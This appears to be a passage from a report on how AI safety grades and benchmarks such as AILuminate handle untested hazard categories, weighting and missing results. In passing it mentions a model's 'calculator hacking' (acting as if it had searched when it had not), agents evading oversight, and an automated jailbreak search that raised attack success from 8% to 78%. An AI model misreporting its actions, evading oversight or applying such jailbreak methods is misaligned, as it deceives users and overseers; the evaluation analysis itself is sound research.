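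A more elaborate approach is multiple imputation, which the statistician Donald Rubin developed. The grader draws several plausible values for each missing score, calculates the overall score with each, and reports the average and the spread. If three draws gave the two missing categories an average of 30, 60 and 90, the overall scores would be 66, 78 and 90. The average is 78, but the scores range from a D to an A, which is too wide for the average to be reliable. Rubin recommended the method for datasets that one group builds and another uses, as with graders and buyers. He made the builders responsible for modelling the missing data correctly.

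Manski replies that giving them this responsibility achieves nothing if they can't carry it out. The spread of overall scores reflects only the uncertainty in the model. If the grader draws the missing scores from the range of the measured ones, 85 to 95, every draw gives an overall score between 88 and 92. This apparent precision depends on the same assumption as rescaling.

*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies the Heckman model, an economists' method for data missing not at random, to public AI leaderboards. The model estimates two equations together, one for the score and one for whether anybody reported it. The correlation between their unexplained parts, *ρ*, is positive if researchers tend to report results that are better than expected. The data come from an archive of published results, using the eight most-reported datasets for each task. The estimate of *ρ* was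 0.87 for reporting on ImageNet-ReaL, an image-recognition test, which suggests that researchers favoured good results. For machine translation it was −0.90, which suggests the opposite. In 8 of 13 attempts the estimate reached 1 or −1, a common sign that the data can't determine *ρ*.

The method lacked a factor that affects whether researchers report a result but doesn't affect the result itself. The paper suggests conference page limits and dataset release dates as candidates. It presents its figures as a caution, not an estimate of the bias. The figures also concern capabilities such as translation, and developers may leave out those results for different reasons than they leave out safety results. So a grader can't tell from this evidence how far to adjust a leaderboard average, and can't always tell in which direction.

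The handbook treats missing data as a separate step in building an index. It recommends that builders explain their method, measure the reliability of each imputed value, and later recalculate the results with other methods. It also quotes Dempster and Rubin's warning that imputation is "both seductive and dangerous", because it can lull people into believing that the data are complete. For a safety grade, the recalculation is probably the most useful of these steps. If plausible methods give anything from an F to an A, readers should know this before they rely on the grade.

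### The incentive to leave a test out

So far the missing scores have been fixed facts, but often somebody chooses which tests to run or publish. Suppose a category has weight *w* and would score *x*, and the other categories average *R*. With the category included, the overall score is (1 − *w*)*R* + *wx*. If the grader rescales, the score without it is *R*. Leaving it out therefore changes the score by

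*R* − [(1 − *w*)*R* + *wx*] = *w*(*R* − *x*).

This is positive exactly when *x* is less than *R*. So under rescaling, leaving out a category raises the overall score if that category would have scored below the average of the rest, and lowers the overall score if the category would have scored above that average.

Suppose the invented system's developer tests it privately and finds that it would score 60 on biological weapons and 40 on loss of control. Publishing every score gives an average of 74, a C. Withholding loss of control raises it to 82.5, a B, and withholding biological weapons as well raises it to 90, an A. The formula also lets the developer withhold self-harm, which raises the score to 92.5, and then fraud, which leaves only hate, at 95. Withholding any category that scores below the current average raises the average, so the developer could continue until the overall score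 reflects only the best category.

The developer can do this with only a rough idea of the model's weak spots. An honest grader who skips loss of control because the tests are difficult to build produces the same inflated score if the system would have done badly on them. In *Step 3*, Domínguez-Torreiro and Damioli (2018) warn that ignoring missing values can encourage countries not to report poor performance.

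The choice of rule decides which results are worth hiding.

| Rule | What an unmeasured category counts as | Invented system | When withholding a result raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | The system's average in the measured categories | 90 (A) | It is below the system's average elsewhere |
| Average of other systems | Here, 70 and 50 | 78 (C) | It is below the other systems' average |
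| Neutral fill | 50 | 74 (C) | It is below 50 |
| Worst-score rule | 0 | 54 (F) | Never |

Filling in missing scores with the average of other systems has a further problem when many developers can withhold results, because the average can rise as the lowest scores disappear. For example, five developers might have systems that would score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a test. The average is 60, so the two lowest withhold their results, which raises the published average to 80. The developer with 60 now does better by withholding too, because the remaining two scores average 90, and then the developer with 80 does the same. Only the score of 100 is left, and the grader fills it in for the other four. Real developers may not be so calculating.

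The worst-score rule removes this incentive, although its score is a poor estimate. A grader could use the rule to encourage disclosure and report the range alongside the score, so that readers don't mistake the penalty for a measurement.

### Refusing to give a grade

A grader can also apply a minimum-coverage rule, withholding the overall grade from any system whose coverage falls below a set threshold. The invented system would get a grade at a threshold of 50% but not at 65%.

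The 65% threshold common in work on composite indicators comes from the JRC's training courses; the OECD handbook's chapters on missing data don't contain it. Damioli gave it in 2018 as a rule of thumb: each indicator should have data for at least 65% of the countries, and each country should have data for at least 65% of the indicators. He added that the threshold should reflect how important the indicators are, and that strong correlations between them can justify more gaps. A year later Domínguez-Torreiro asked for 65% to 75% of the indicators for each country but only 50% of the countries for each indicator. Neither derives these numbers, so a safety grader who uses 65% is following a convention.

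Domínguez-Torreiro's more useful advice is to apply the threshold within each dimension of an index as well as to the whole. He cites the Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries. In 2019 a country needed data for at least two-thirds of the indicators in each half of the index, and scores for at least two of the three parts of each main heading. If the safety grader sorted the five categories into everyday and catastrophic harms, the invented system would have full coverage of the first group and none of the second, so it would fail any threshold applied to each group.

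Without such a condition, the rule is easy to get around. For instance, splitting fraud into three tested categories would lift the invented system over the 65% threshold. A threshold also lets a developer leave out the categories where its system does badly. With twelve equally weighted categories, a developer has to report eight to reach 65%. If its system would score 95 on eight and 40 on the other four, reporting all twelve gives about 77, a C. Reporting only the eight high scores gives 95, an A, if the grader rescales.

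A coverage threshold determines only whether to publish a grade. The grader still needs another rule for handling the missing categories. At 65% coverage, the possible overall scores span 35 points, or three and a half letter bands.

Refusing to give a grade is still the honest choice when the overall score could be anything from F to A. But buyers must then decide without a grade, and a developer that expects a bad grade might prefer none. A grader can reduce both problems by publishing the category results and naming the missing tests.

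### Averages and the lowest grade

All the rules so far end in an ordinary average, which lets a good score in one category make up for a bad one in another. The handbook calls this compensability and illustrates it with two imaginary countries. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and the other scores 6 on all of them. Both average 6, although life in them would be very different. In a safety grade, a chatbot's high score for politeness could similarly make up for a low score for helping with a biological weapon.

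A geometric mean reduces the problem. The grader raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

*G* = *s*₁^*w*₁ × *s*₂^*w*₂ × … × *s*ₙ^*w*ₙ.

The uneven country then gets 2.14 and the even one still gets 6. The OECD handbook points out that this gives countries more reason to work on their weaknesses. Raising one of the uneven country's low scores by one point increases its total by 19%, while the same improvement increases the even country's total by only 4%.

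When developers can withhold results, however, a geometric mean also gives them more reason to hide their weaknesses. Suppose the invented system would score 10 on a fourth category. Leaving that category out raises the ordinary average by 20 points, from 70 to 90, but raises the geometric mean by 38, from 51.9 to 89.9. Rescaling a geometric mean also relies on the same kind of unstated assumption as before, that the missing categories match the geometric mean of the measured ones.

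The strictest option is the lowest-grade rule, which sets the overall grade to the worst category grade. If the grader ignores unmeasured categories, the invented system gets a B, because its lowest measured score is 85, for self-harm.

| Treatment of the two gaps | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 90 (A) | 89.9 (B) | 85 (B) |
| Fill with 50 | 74 (C) | 71.1 (C) | 50 (F) |
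| Fill with 0 | 54 (F) | 0 (F) | 0 (F) |
| Fill with 100 | 94 (A) | 93.8 (A) | 85 (B) |

The last two rows show the ends of the score range, which is 40 points wide for the ordinary average, 85 for the lowest score and nearly 94 for the geometric mean. The methods that penalize bad results most are therefore also the most sensitive to missing ones. The geometric mean has a further problem, because a single zero makes the whole score zero. Saisana and colleagues suggest setting a small positive minimum, such as 0.1. The choice of minimum visibly affects the score, since the invented system would get 5.9 with 0.1 in both gaps and 14.9 with 1 in both.

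Under the lowest-grade rule, an extra test can lower the overall grade but never raise it, because the overall grade is the lowest score on any test. Leaving a hazard untested can therefore make a system look safer than it would if the hazard were tested, but never less safe. Without a requirement on coverage, a developer gains nothing by publishing any test after the first, whereas an ordinary average at least gives it a reason to publish results that are better than its average. Graders who choose the lowest-grade rule because it seems cautious may end up rewarding the developers that test least.

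The rule still allows some conclusions when data are incomplete. The invented system can't get better than a B, whatever the missing tests would show. If it had received an F for self-harm, its overall grade would be an F regardless of the gaps. One well-supported result can therefore justify a bad grade, but an A requires an A in every listed category.

Using the lowest category grade as the overall grade gives a developer no credit for improving any category except the worst, and it makes the overall grade sensitive to errors in individual tests. Suppose a system deserves the same grade in all twelve categories of a benchmark, and each test has an independent 5% chance of grading it too low. The chance that at least one test does so, and lowers the overall grade, is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

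As a compromise, Saisana and colleagues suggest that composite indicators allow some compensation within small groups of indicators, where it does less harm, and less between the main dimensions. A safety grader could average results over many prompts within a category such as fraud or self-harm, then take the lowest grade across categories. The invented system would then get "B or worse" until someone runs the two missing tests.

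## Setting the weights of tested and untested categories

So far all five of the invented system's categories have had equal weight, so biological weapons count no more than hate. Suppose the grader instead sets weights of 0.1 each for fraud, hate and self-harm, 0.4 for biological weapons and 0.3 for loss of control. The three measured scores now contribute only 27 points (9 + 9.5 + 8.5). Coverage by weight, the share of the total weight that has a test result, falls from 60% to 30%.

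| | Equal weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage by weight | 60% | 30% |
| Rescaled score | 90 (A) | 90 (A) |
| Gaps filled with 50 | 74 (C) | 62 (D) |
| Gaps filled with 0 | 54 (F) | 27 (F) |
| Score range | 54 to 94 | 27 to 97 |

The rescaled score stays at 90 because leaving a category out of an average gives it a weight of zero, whatever weight the grader announced. A grader who thinks biological weapons matter four times as much as fraud publishes the same A as one who thinks they matter equally. A fully tested system would be graded on the announced weights, while this system is graded on fraud, hate and self-harm at a third each, so the two grades aren't really comparable.

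The new weights also increase the gain from hiding results. In the earlier example, a developer gained 16 points by withholding a 60 on biological weapons and a 40 on loss of control. Under the new weights, the developer gains 27 points, going from 63 to 90. When a grader rescales and puts the most weight on the worst hazards, developers with weak results on those hazards have the strongest reason to skip those tests.

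A category should get zero weight when it is inapplicable rather than unmeasured. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing the security of AI agents, combines three scores for each task. One score measures whether the agent recognises an outside source of danger, such as a poisoned instruction. It gets zero weight in tasks where the danger comes from the agent's own mistakes, because there is no outside source to recognise.

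### Weights that come from counting prompts

A benchmark that pools all its prompts and reports the percentage of unsafe answers weights each category by its share of the prompts. This simple method would work well if the prompts were a representative sample of what people ask, but the number of prompts in a category often depends on how easy they are to write.

Version 0.5 of MLCommons's benchmark, from 2024, is an extreme case. The hate category had 27,250 of the 43,090 prompts, or 63%, while indiscriminate weapons had 2,290, or 5%. Hate had fewer basic phrases than weapons, 100 against 110, but twelve times as many prompts because, as Vidgen and colleagues explain, the templates repeated its phrases for different protected groups. If all the answers were pooled into one rate, a model that failed a tenth of the hate prompts and no others would have 6.3% unsafe answers and look more dangerous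 than a model that failed every weapons prompt and no others, which would have 5.3%.

Version 0.5 took its overall grade from the worst category, so this imbalance didn't affect the grade, but it did affect the 1.2% overall rate published for the reference model. Pooling the prompts gives 1.16%, whereas averaging the seven categories equally gives 1.09%.

AILuminate 1.0 also pools its answers, but Ghosh and colleagues specify 1,000 prompts for each of its twelve categories, so each category has a weight of one-twelfth. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, also weights its categories equally, with ten prompts for each of 44 categories. It adopted this design after finding that ten earlier datasets had far more prompts about fraud and hacking than about self-harm. Ten prompts give only a rough estimate for each category, since a model that passes ten independent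 prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 26%.

The effect of the choice of weights is clearer in a test of capability. *Dual Exam* (2026) ranks AI agents twice, first weighting every test item equally and then weighting its four domains equally. GPT-6 Astra comes first both times, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash moves from sixth to second with the same answers.

Graders can also weight categories by data quality, giving more weight to those with plentiful, reliable results. The OECD handbook warns that this favours whatever is easy to measure. In a safety grade, this method would reduce the weight of hazards such as loss of control because their tests are poor.

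### Equal shares

Most composite indicators give every component the same weight. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for the governance of AI-controlled robots, defends this as a neutral default that favours no dimension in advance. Equal weights are also easy to explain and hard for a grader to manipulate towards a preferred result. The overall scores on Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard are simple averages of the scores for the EU Code's four risks. Two AI judges graded 6,605 answers on manipulation and 550 on loss of control for that index, so pooling those answers would have given manipulation twelve times the weight of loss of control.

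The OECD handbook is more critical of equal weights, noting that they still imply that all the components are worth the same and can hide the lack of any evidence for the weighting.

With equal weights, the grade also depends on how the grader divides the categories. Splitting one of *n* categories into *k* parts raises its combined weight from 1/*n* to *k*/(*n* + *k* − 1). If the grader splits the invented system's fraud category into three tested parts that each score 90, fraud's weight rises from 20% to 43%. The bottom of the score range rises from 54 to 64, although the system's answers have not changed. Splitting biological weapons into three untested parts instead lowers the bottom of the range from 54 to 39. As with coverage, dividing the original category's weight among its parts prevents both changes.

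Grouping the categories has a similar effect. AILuminate lists five physical hazards, five non-physical ones and two contextual ones (sexual content and specialized advice). Equal weights could be given either to the 12 categories or to the three groups. Switching from categories to groups would raise sexual content from 8.3% of the total to 16.7% and lower indiscriminate weapons from 8.3% to 6.7%.

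Double counting is harder to detect. If two categories measure nearly the same thing, the overall grade counts that thing under both weights. The handbook suggests checking for high correlations but warns against relying on them alone, because two correlated indicators may still measure different things. An untested category has no scores to correlate, so the grader has to judge the overlap from the definitions.

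### Weighting by how often a hazard arises

A grader can also weight each category by how common such requests are in real use. Yu and colleagues did this in their comparison of self-harm and hate, with the adjustment

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence.

The prevalences come from *WildChat* (2024), which reports how often OpenAI's moderation software flagged text in about a million ChatGPT conversations. These are the results for Claude 3 Haiku.

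| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Estimated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 |
| Violence | 84.8% | 0.79% | 0.0012 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 0.0115 |

The last two rows differ from Yu and colleagues' main table, which swaps the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content. The prevalences are not swapped, so the printed results don't follow from the printed inputs, which would give about 0.0015 for violence and 0.0090 for sexual content. The rows here use the correct pairing from the appendix, where the result for sexual content is 0.0115. The main text incorrectly gives that result for violence.

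If a grader used these prevalences as weights, sexual content would get 86% of the total weight and self-harm less than 1%. Such weights can change how models rank overall, although Yu and colleagues write that their adjustment preserves the ranking. Their claim holds within a category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number. The unweighted average of the four refusal rates is 85% for Claude 3 Opus and 83% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. When the categories are weighted by frequency, Opus gives about 20 bad answers per 1,000 messages and Llama about 14, because Opus refuses fewer sexual requests. An operator of an adult app might not count those sexual answers as failures.

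Frequency data also have gaps. The moderation categories in *WildChat* are harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, so they provide weights for only two of the invented system's five categories. Loss of control may never appear in such data, because an agent can evade oversight without any user asking it to.

Developers have better data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model, has a new model write the next reply, and counts the misbehaviour. The resulting rate reflects both how often a hazard comes up and how often the model fails when it does. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst prediction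 for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

Even a million real conversations reveal little about very rare failures. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, so a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. They suggest oversampling the conversations where trouble is more likely and then correcting for the oversampling, but note that this won't help if a new model's abilities create dangers that old conversations don't bring out.

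Graders also need to separate how often a hazard occurs from how many people use the product. In a small benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave substandard answers about suicide attempts at the same rate, 12.5%. They estimated the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at 14 times that from Claude, mostly because they assumed that GPT-5.6 Sol reached far more teenagers. The harm estimate could help a health ministry decide where to act first, but a school choosing between the two models should ignore it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about crash counts for self-driving cars, which mean little without the number of miles driven.

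### Adding severity

Weighting categories by frequency alone gives rare catastrophes almost no effect on a grade. Suppose that, in every million conversations, 1,000 people ask for help with fraud and one asks for help with a biological weapon. If those were the only two categories, biological weapons would get about 0.1% of the weight. A model that helped with every biological weapons request would lose about a tenth of a point out of 100. If nobody had tested for biological weapons, coverage by weight would still be about 99.9%, and the score range would be only about a tenth of a point wide.

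In an appendix, Yu and colleagues add severity as a third factor. As an example, they estimate what copyright violations might cost a medium-sized chatbot company. They multiply a 0.6% failure rate by the share of queries that are jailbreaks (about 1%), the share of infringements that reach court (about 0.2%), 3.65 million queries a year and a typical award of $31,591. The result is roughly $10,000 a year.

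The severity figure is the least reliable part of the estimate. Awards in the data range from a few hundred dollars to several million, and $31,591 is their average on a logarithmic scale, which is lower than the ordinary average needed to calculate an expected loss. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher, and so is the expected loss. Rare, very large losses make up much of the total, but the logarithmic average gives them little weight.

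Few benchmarks address this problem. Of the 36 benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' survey that distinguish levels of severity, only 14 justify the levels, by citing earlier research, industry standards or AI usage policies. The others rely on the designers' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark that combines pictures and text, had GPT-4o rate severity from 0 to 10, but the scale puts everything from lethal to catastrophic harm between 7 and 10. It also uses the average rating as a metric, so four harms rated 2, all minor and reversible, count as much as one rated 8.

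Many scales are also too short to offset differences in frequency. *SciHazard* (2026), which tests for dangerous scientific help, scores each answer as

*S* = *H* × *R* × (*E* + *N*)/8,

where *H* is the severity of the request from 1 to 5, *R* is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise, and *E* and *N* rate from 1 to 4 how usable the answer is and how much new risk it adds. The most severe request therefore counts at most five times as much as the mildest. In *WildChat*, sexual content was about 119 times as common as self-harm. Even with a severity of 5 for self-harm and 1 for sexual content, self-harm would get only 4% of their combined weight. To offset frequency, a severity scale has to span about as many orders of magnitude as the frequencies do.

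Merging severity and likelihood into one label can also hide unlikely catastrophes. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades unsafe answers on four levels. In the paper's summary, harm is "negligible" if its likelihood is extremely low and "high" if its worst-case severity is high. An extremely unlikely catastrophe fits both descriptions, and a grader who chooses "negligible" removes it from the results.

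Some researchers reject this kind of calculation for AI altogether. Yu and colleagues cite Dobbe's argument that AI failures emerge from interactions between people, institutions and software, which estimates for separate components don't capture. Yu and colleagues reply that this is also true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and add safety margins. That seems a fair defence of rough severity weights, but not of reporting the resulting score to a decimal place.

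### Asking experts

There is no formula for how much worse one harm is than another, so graders often ask experts. In the budget allocation method, each expert distributes a fixed number of points, say 100, among the categories. According to the OECD handbook, this works for up to 10 or 12 categories, and the task becomes too taxing with more. AILuminate's 12 categories are at that limit, and *SORRY-Bench*'s 44 are well over it.

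Unlike prompt counts or usage data, expert judgment can supply a weight for a hazard that has never occurred and has no test. But an average treats weights as rates of exchange between categories, which experts may not intend. If biological weapons have a weight of 0.4 and fraud has a weight of 0.1, a four-point gain on fraud makes up for a one-point loss on biological weapons. An expert who calls biological weapons "four times as important" may not accept any gain on fraud as making up for that loss.

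Designers who set the weights themselves often explain them only vaguely. *CORTEX* (2025), a scheme for scoring the risk of AI systems, says its default weights reflect "policy relevance, traceability sensitivity, and control maturity considerations". Users can change them, which is sensible but also lets a company choose weights that suit its product. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), a ranking of countries, gives its three pillars weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. A preliminary audit compared these with equal weights and found that the choice mattered for a few countries, mainly in the middle of the ranking.

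This kind of check is useful for any grade. *EmbodiedGovBench* recommends ranking systems under at least three sets of weights and reporting any changes in the ranking. For the invented system, a third grader might care mostly about everyday harms and assign weights of 0.3 each to fraud, hate and self-harm and 0.05 each to the two untested categories. The score would then fall between 81 and 91, so this grader could promise at least a B without further tests.

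The rescaled score is 90 under all three sets of weights. A grader who ran the check on rescaled scores would conclude that the A was robust, even though the check gave no weight to the two untested hazards.

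## Grading AI models from benchmark tests

MLCommons has tried two of these rules on real chatbots. Version 0.5 of its benchmark, released in 2024, set a system's overall grade equal to its worst category grade. Its replacement, AILuminate 1.0, pools the answers from every category into a single rate. The two rules can give the same answers very different grades, but an untested category doesn't affect the grade under either.

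### Version 0.5 and the worst category

Version 0.5 had tests for seven of its 13 hazard categories. Meta's LlamaGuard, an automatic evaluator, labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. A system's grade in each category depended mainly on how its percentage of unsafe answers compared with that of a reference model. A rate more than four times the reference meant "high risk", and a rate of half the reference or less meant "moderate-low risk". Only the best grade, "low risk", had a fixed limit, which was 0.1% unsafe answers.

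Vidgen and colleagues also considered fixed limits for every grade, but they had little evidence about what percentage of unsafe answers would be dangerous. They rejected ranking the systems because a safe system could then get a bad grade if the others were safer. Using a reference model bases the standard on what is achievable and lets it differ between categories, though the differences can be odd. The reference model gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the weapons prompts and 3.0% of the prompts about sex-related crimes. A system that gave unsafe answers to 1.3% of the prompts in each category would therefore be "high risk" for weapons and "moderate-low risk" for sex-related crimes.

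Vidgen and colleagues used a system's lowest category grade as its overall grade to avoid overstating its safety. They rated five of the 13 models they tested as high risk, four as moderate and four as moderate-low. Testing the six categories they did not test could have lowered these grades but not raised them.

Vidgen and colleagues warned that the benchmark has only "negative predictive power", meaning that it can reveal weaknesses but can't show that a model has none. Even the weaknesses it found were uncertain, because LlamaGuard was often wrong. Human annotators checked 660 answers that LlamaGuard had flagged as unsafe and agreed about only 358 (54%).

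### AILuminate 1.0 and the pooled rate

Ghosh and colleagues define a system's score in AILuminate 1.0 as

*S* = (violating answers ÷ all answers) × 100%,

and then compare it with the score of a reference system:

ratio = *S* of the system ÷ *S* of the reference.

The same formulas produce the overall grade, from all 12,000 answers, and each category grade, from the 1,000 answers to that category's prompts. The bands are a little stricter than in version 0.5.

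| AILuminate 1.0 | Requirement | Nearest grade in version 0.5 | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | *S* of 0.1% or less | Low risk | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less | Moderate-low risk | Ratio of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 | Moderate risk | Similar to the reference |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 | Moderate-high risk | Ratio of 2 to 4 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more | High risk | Ratio above 4 |

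The reference combines the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that anyone can download. It takes the worse of their two scores, overall and in each category, so at least two freely available models always get an overall grade of Good or better. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, so a Good from 2025 may correspond to a higher rate of violations than a later Good.

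The first English results, in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, covered 15 systems built on models from 2024. None got Excellent, four got Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. The system graded Poor was OLMo, an older model that MLCommons had included as a control. Two of Mistral's models rose from Fair to Good when MLCommons tested them with output moderation, a filter on their answers, so a grade applies to the configuration tested.

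Pooling is also much less sensitive than the lowest-grade rule to bad luck in a single category. Suppose the reference rate and a system's true rate are both 1% in every category. With 1,000 independent prompts in a category, the system has about an 8% chance of 15 or more violations, enough to lower that category's grade from Good to Fair or worse. The pooled grade would fall only if the system had at least 180 violations in 12,000 answers, which is extremely unlikely when the expected number is 120.

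### An invented system with one bad category

The drawback of pooling appears when a system does badly in one category. In another invented example, the reference rate is again 1% overall and in each category. The system gives no violating answers in eleven categories, but in the twelfth, indiscriminate weapons, it gives 120 violating answers to 1,000 prompts, or 12%.

The system's pooled rate is 120 ÷ 12,000 = 1%, the same as the reference, so its overall grade is Good. Its rate for weapons is twelve times the reference, so its grade in that category is Poor. A buyer who looks only at the overall grade will miss this and think the system is average.

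Without the weapons test, the system would have had no violations in 11,000 answers and would have been graded Excellent. The version 0.5 rule grades the tested system more harshly but has the same flaw when the test is missing.

| Weapons category | Pooled rule (AILuminate 1.0) | Lowest-grade rule (version 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, 12% violations | Good | High risk |
| Never tested, so left out | Excellent | Low risk |
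| Never tested, counted as 100% violations | Poor | High risk |

Leaving out the weapons test raises the grade by two steps under the pooled rule. Under the lowest-grade rule, used in version 0.5, it raises the grade from the bottom of the scale to the top. The lowest-grade rule is therefore the more cautious of the two only when every category has a test.

The missing category, weapons, can determine the overall grade even though it is only a twelfth of the total. If the violation rate for weapons is *x* and the other eleven rates are zero, the pooled rate is *x*/12, and every overall grade is possible depending on *x*.

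| Violation rate for weapons | Pooled rate | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.2% | Up to 0.1% | Excellent |
| Above 1.2% and up to 6% | Up to 0.5% | Very Good |
| Above 6% and below 18% | Below 1.5% | Good |
| 18% to just under 36% | Below 3% | Fair |
| 36% or more | 3% or more | Poor |

Coverage here is 11 out of 12, or 92%, well above the usual 65% threshold. In the earlier example with scores out of 100, a gap of this size would leave a range of about eight points, less than one letter band. AILuminate's bands are much narrower when the reference rate is 1%, because the whole span from Excellent to the start of Poor lies between 0% and 3%.

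### What changes at real reference rates

A reference rate of 1% makes the arithmetic easy, but MLCommons has used much higher rates. A detailed report on its results site gives the grade boundaries for each category. The boundary between Good and Fair is 1.5 times the reference rate, so dividing it by 1.5 gives reference rates of about 15% for suicide and self-harm, 17% for privacy, 22% for violent crimes and 24% for sexual content.

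These rates probably overstate how often the reference models misbehave. Ghosh and colleagues designed the evaluator to avoid passing unsafe answers as safe, so it often flags safe answers as unsafe. They argue that this has little effect on the grades, because the evaluator makes the same mistakes about the reference models. That is partly true of the ratio, but Excellent depends on an absolute limit of 0.1%. If the evaluator wrongly flagged one safe answer in 500, a perfectly safe system would score 0.2% and miss the top grade. The invented system's Excellent grade therefore depends on assuming that the evaluator never makes this mistake.

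A high reference rate also makes the overall grade less sensitive to a very poor result in one category. Suppose a system gives violating answers to all 1,000 weapons prompts and to none of the other 11,000 prompts. Its pooled rate is only 8.3%.

| Reference rate | Ratio | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3 | Poor |
| 5% | 1.7 | Fair |
| 10% | 0.83 | Good |
| 15% | 0.56 | Good |
| 20% | 0.42 | Very Good |

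When the reference rate is above 16.7%, a system that fails every test in one category and none in the others gets an overall grade of Very Good. Few real systems are likely to be this lopsided, but at these rates the overall grade offers little protection against one that is.

Missing results also matter less when the reference rate is high. With a reference rate of 15%, a system that violated on 10% of the prompts in eleven categories would have an overall rate between 9.2% and 17.5%, depending on the twelfth, and any rate in that range is graded Good. A grader could give that grade without running the twelfth test, but only because the grade would be the same even if the system answered every request for help with a weapon.

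Category grades can also fail to flag a system that violates often. In the Simplified Chinese version, which is still a demonstration, the grade boundaries in MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble* imply a reference rate of about 60% for indiscriminate weapons. A system that violated on every weapons prompt would have a violation rate 1.7 times the reference rate and would be graded Fair. A grade of Poor requires a ratio of 3, which no system can reach in a category where the reference rate is above 33%.

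### What the twelve categories leave out

AILuminate covers all twelve hazard categories on its own list, but the list leaves out other hazards, including bias, environmental impact and inaccurate medical advice. Ghosh and colleagues also exclude expert attackers and sustained conversations, which limits what is known about all twelve categories.

The prompts represent users who ask for harmful things directly and users who know a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Neither kind adapts to the system's answers, and Ghosh and colleagues expect that an expert who did so would get a substantially higher rate of violations. They describe early work by the company PRISM Eval, whose automated search rewrote prompts and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked against one system were often less effective against another, so a fixed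 set of expert prompts might not show how often an expert could get violations from a given system.

Adding these conditions to the grid shows their effect on coverage. Twelve categories, three kinds of user (the two tested kinds and experts) and two lengths of conversation (one exchange or many) give 72 combinations. AILuminate tests 24 of them, so its coverage by this count is 33%. The combinations aren't equally important, and a critic could easily add more columns, for instance for languages or for countries whose norms differ from the US norms that the assessment standard follows.

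Annotators mark an answer as violating if it breaks the rules of any category, whichever category the prompt came from. If a prompt about violent crime produces instructions for a chemical weapon, the answer counts against the system overall. A benchmark scored this way could therefore catch a few failures in a category that has no prompts of its own. It would record them under the wrong category, though, because the category grades assume that an answer has the same hazard as its prompt.

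If the operator of an adult app excludes sexual content as inapplicable, the grader should also recalculate the overall reference score over the remaining eleven categories. If the grader dropped sexual content only from the system's score, the system would be compared with a reference score that still included the category with the highest reference rate in the results above.

### AILuminate in 2026

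English remains the benchmark's main language. MLCommons added French with version 1.1 in February 2025 and promised Chinese and Hindi for later that year, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). In June 2026, the MLCommons website still listed the safety benchmark as version 1.0 and Hindi as in development. It listed Chinese as supported in one place and as in development in another, probably because MLCommons has published a demonstration version in Chinese, with grades for 15 unnamed systems.

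Some systems get no grade at all. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades three systems and lists three others, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, under "Opt Out" because their providers either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. Leaving them ungraded is better than guessing, and publishing the names at least lets buyers see that results are missing. But the list doesn't show which reason applies to each system, which matters because a company that bans all benchmarking has revealed less about its model than one that asked for a result to be left out.

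A separate benchmark covers jailbreaks and uses the same twelve categories. It has a text-only form and a form that combines text with images, both in English. MLCommons had planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026, but in June its website still described a draft of version 0.5. MLCommons cautions that the evaluator's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

The draft results in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* show how 39 systems' grades changed when they were tested with jailbreak techniques, which the original grade had left out. Thirty-five got a lower grade for resisting jailbreaks than for ordinary safety, 29 of them by one step and six by two, and none got a higher one. Five of the six that fell two steps went from Good to Poor. The assumption behind rescaling would have been too favourable to about 90% of these systems. Jailbreaks are designed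 to make models fail, so other untested hazards may not follow the same pattern.

AILuminate grades don't cover agents. In *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, MLCommons counts 109 models benchmarked across the AILuminate family and describes its work on agents as developing a new standard for evaluating their reliability. If a company gives a well-graded chatbot access to its email and payment systems, the chatbot's grade doesn't apply to the resulting agent.

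### HELM Safety and AIR-Bench

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a leaderboard from Stanford University, averages a model's scores on whole benchmarks instead of on hazard categories. It combines five existing benchmarks that together cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. A model's overall score is the unweighted mean of its five benchmark scores, where 1 is best.

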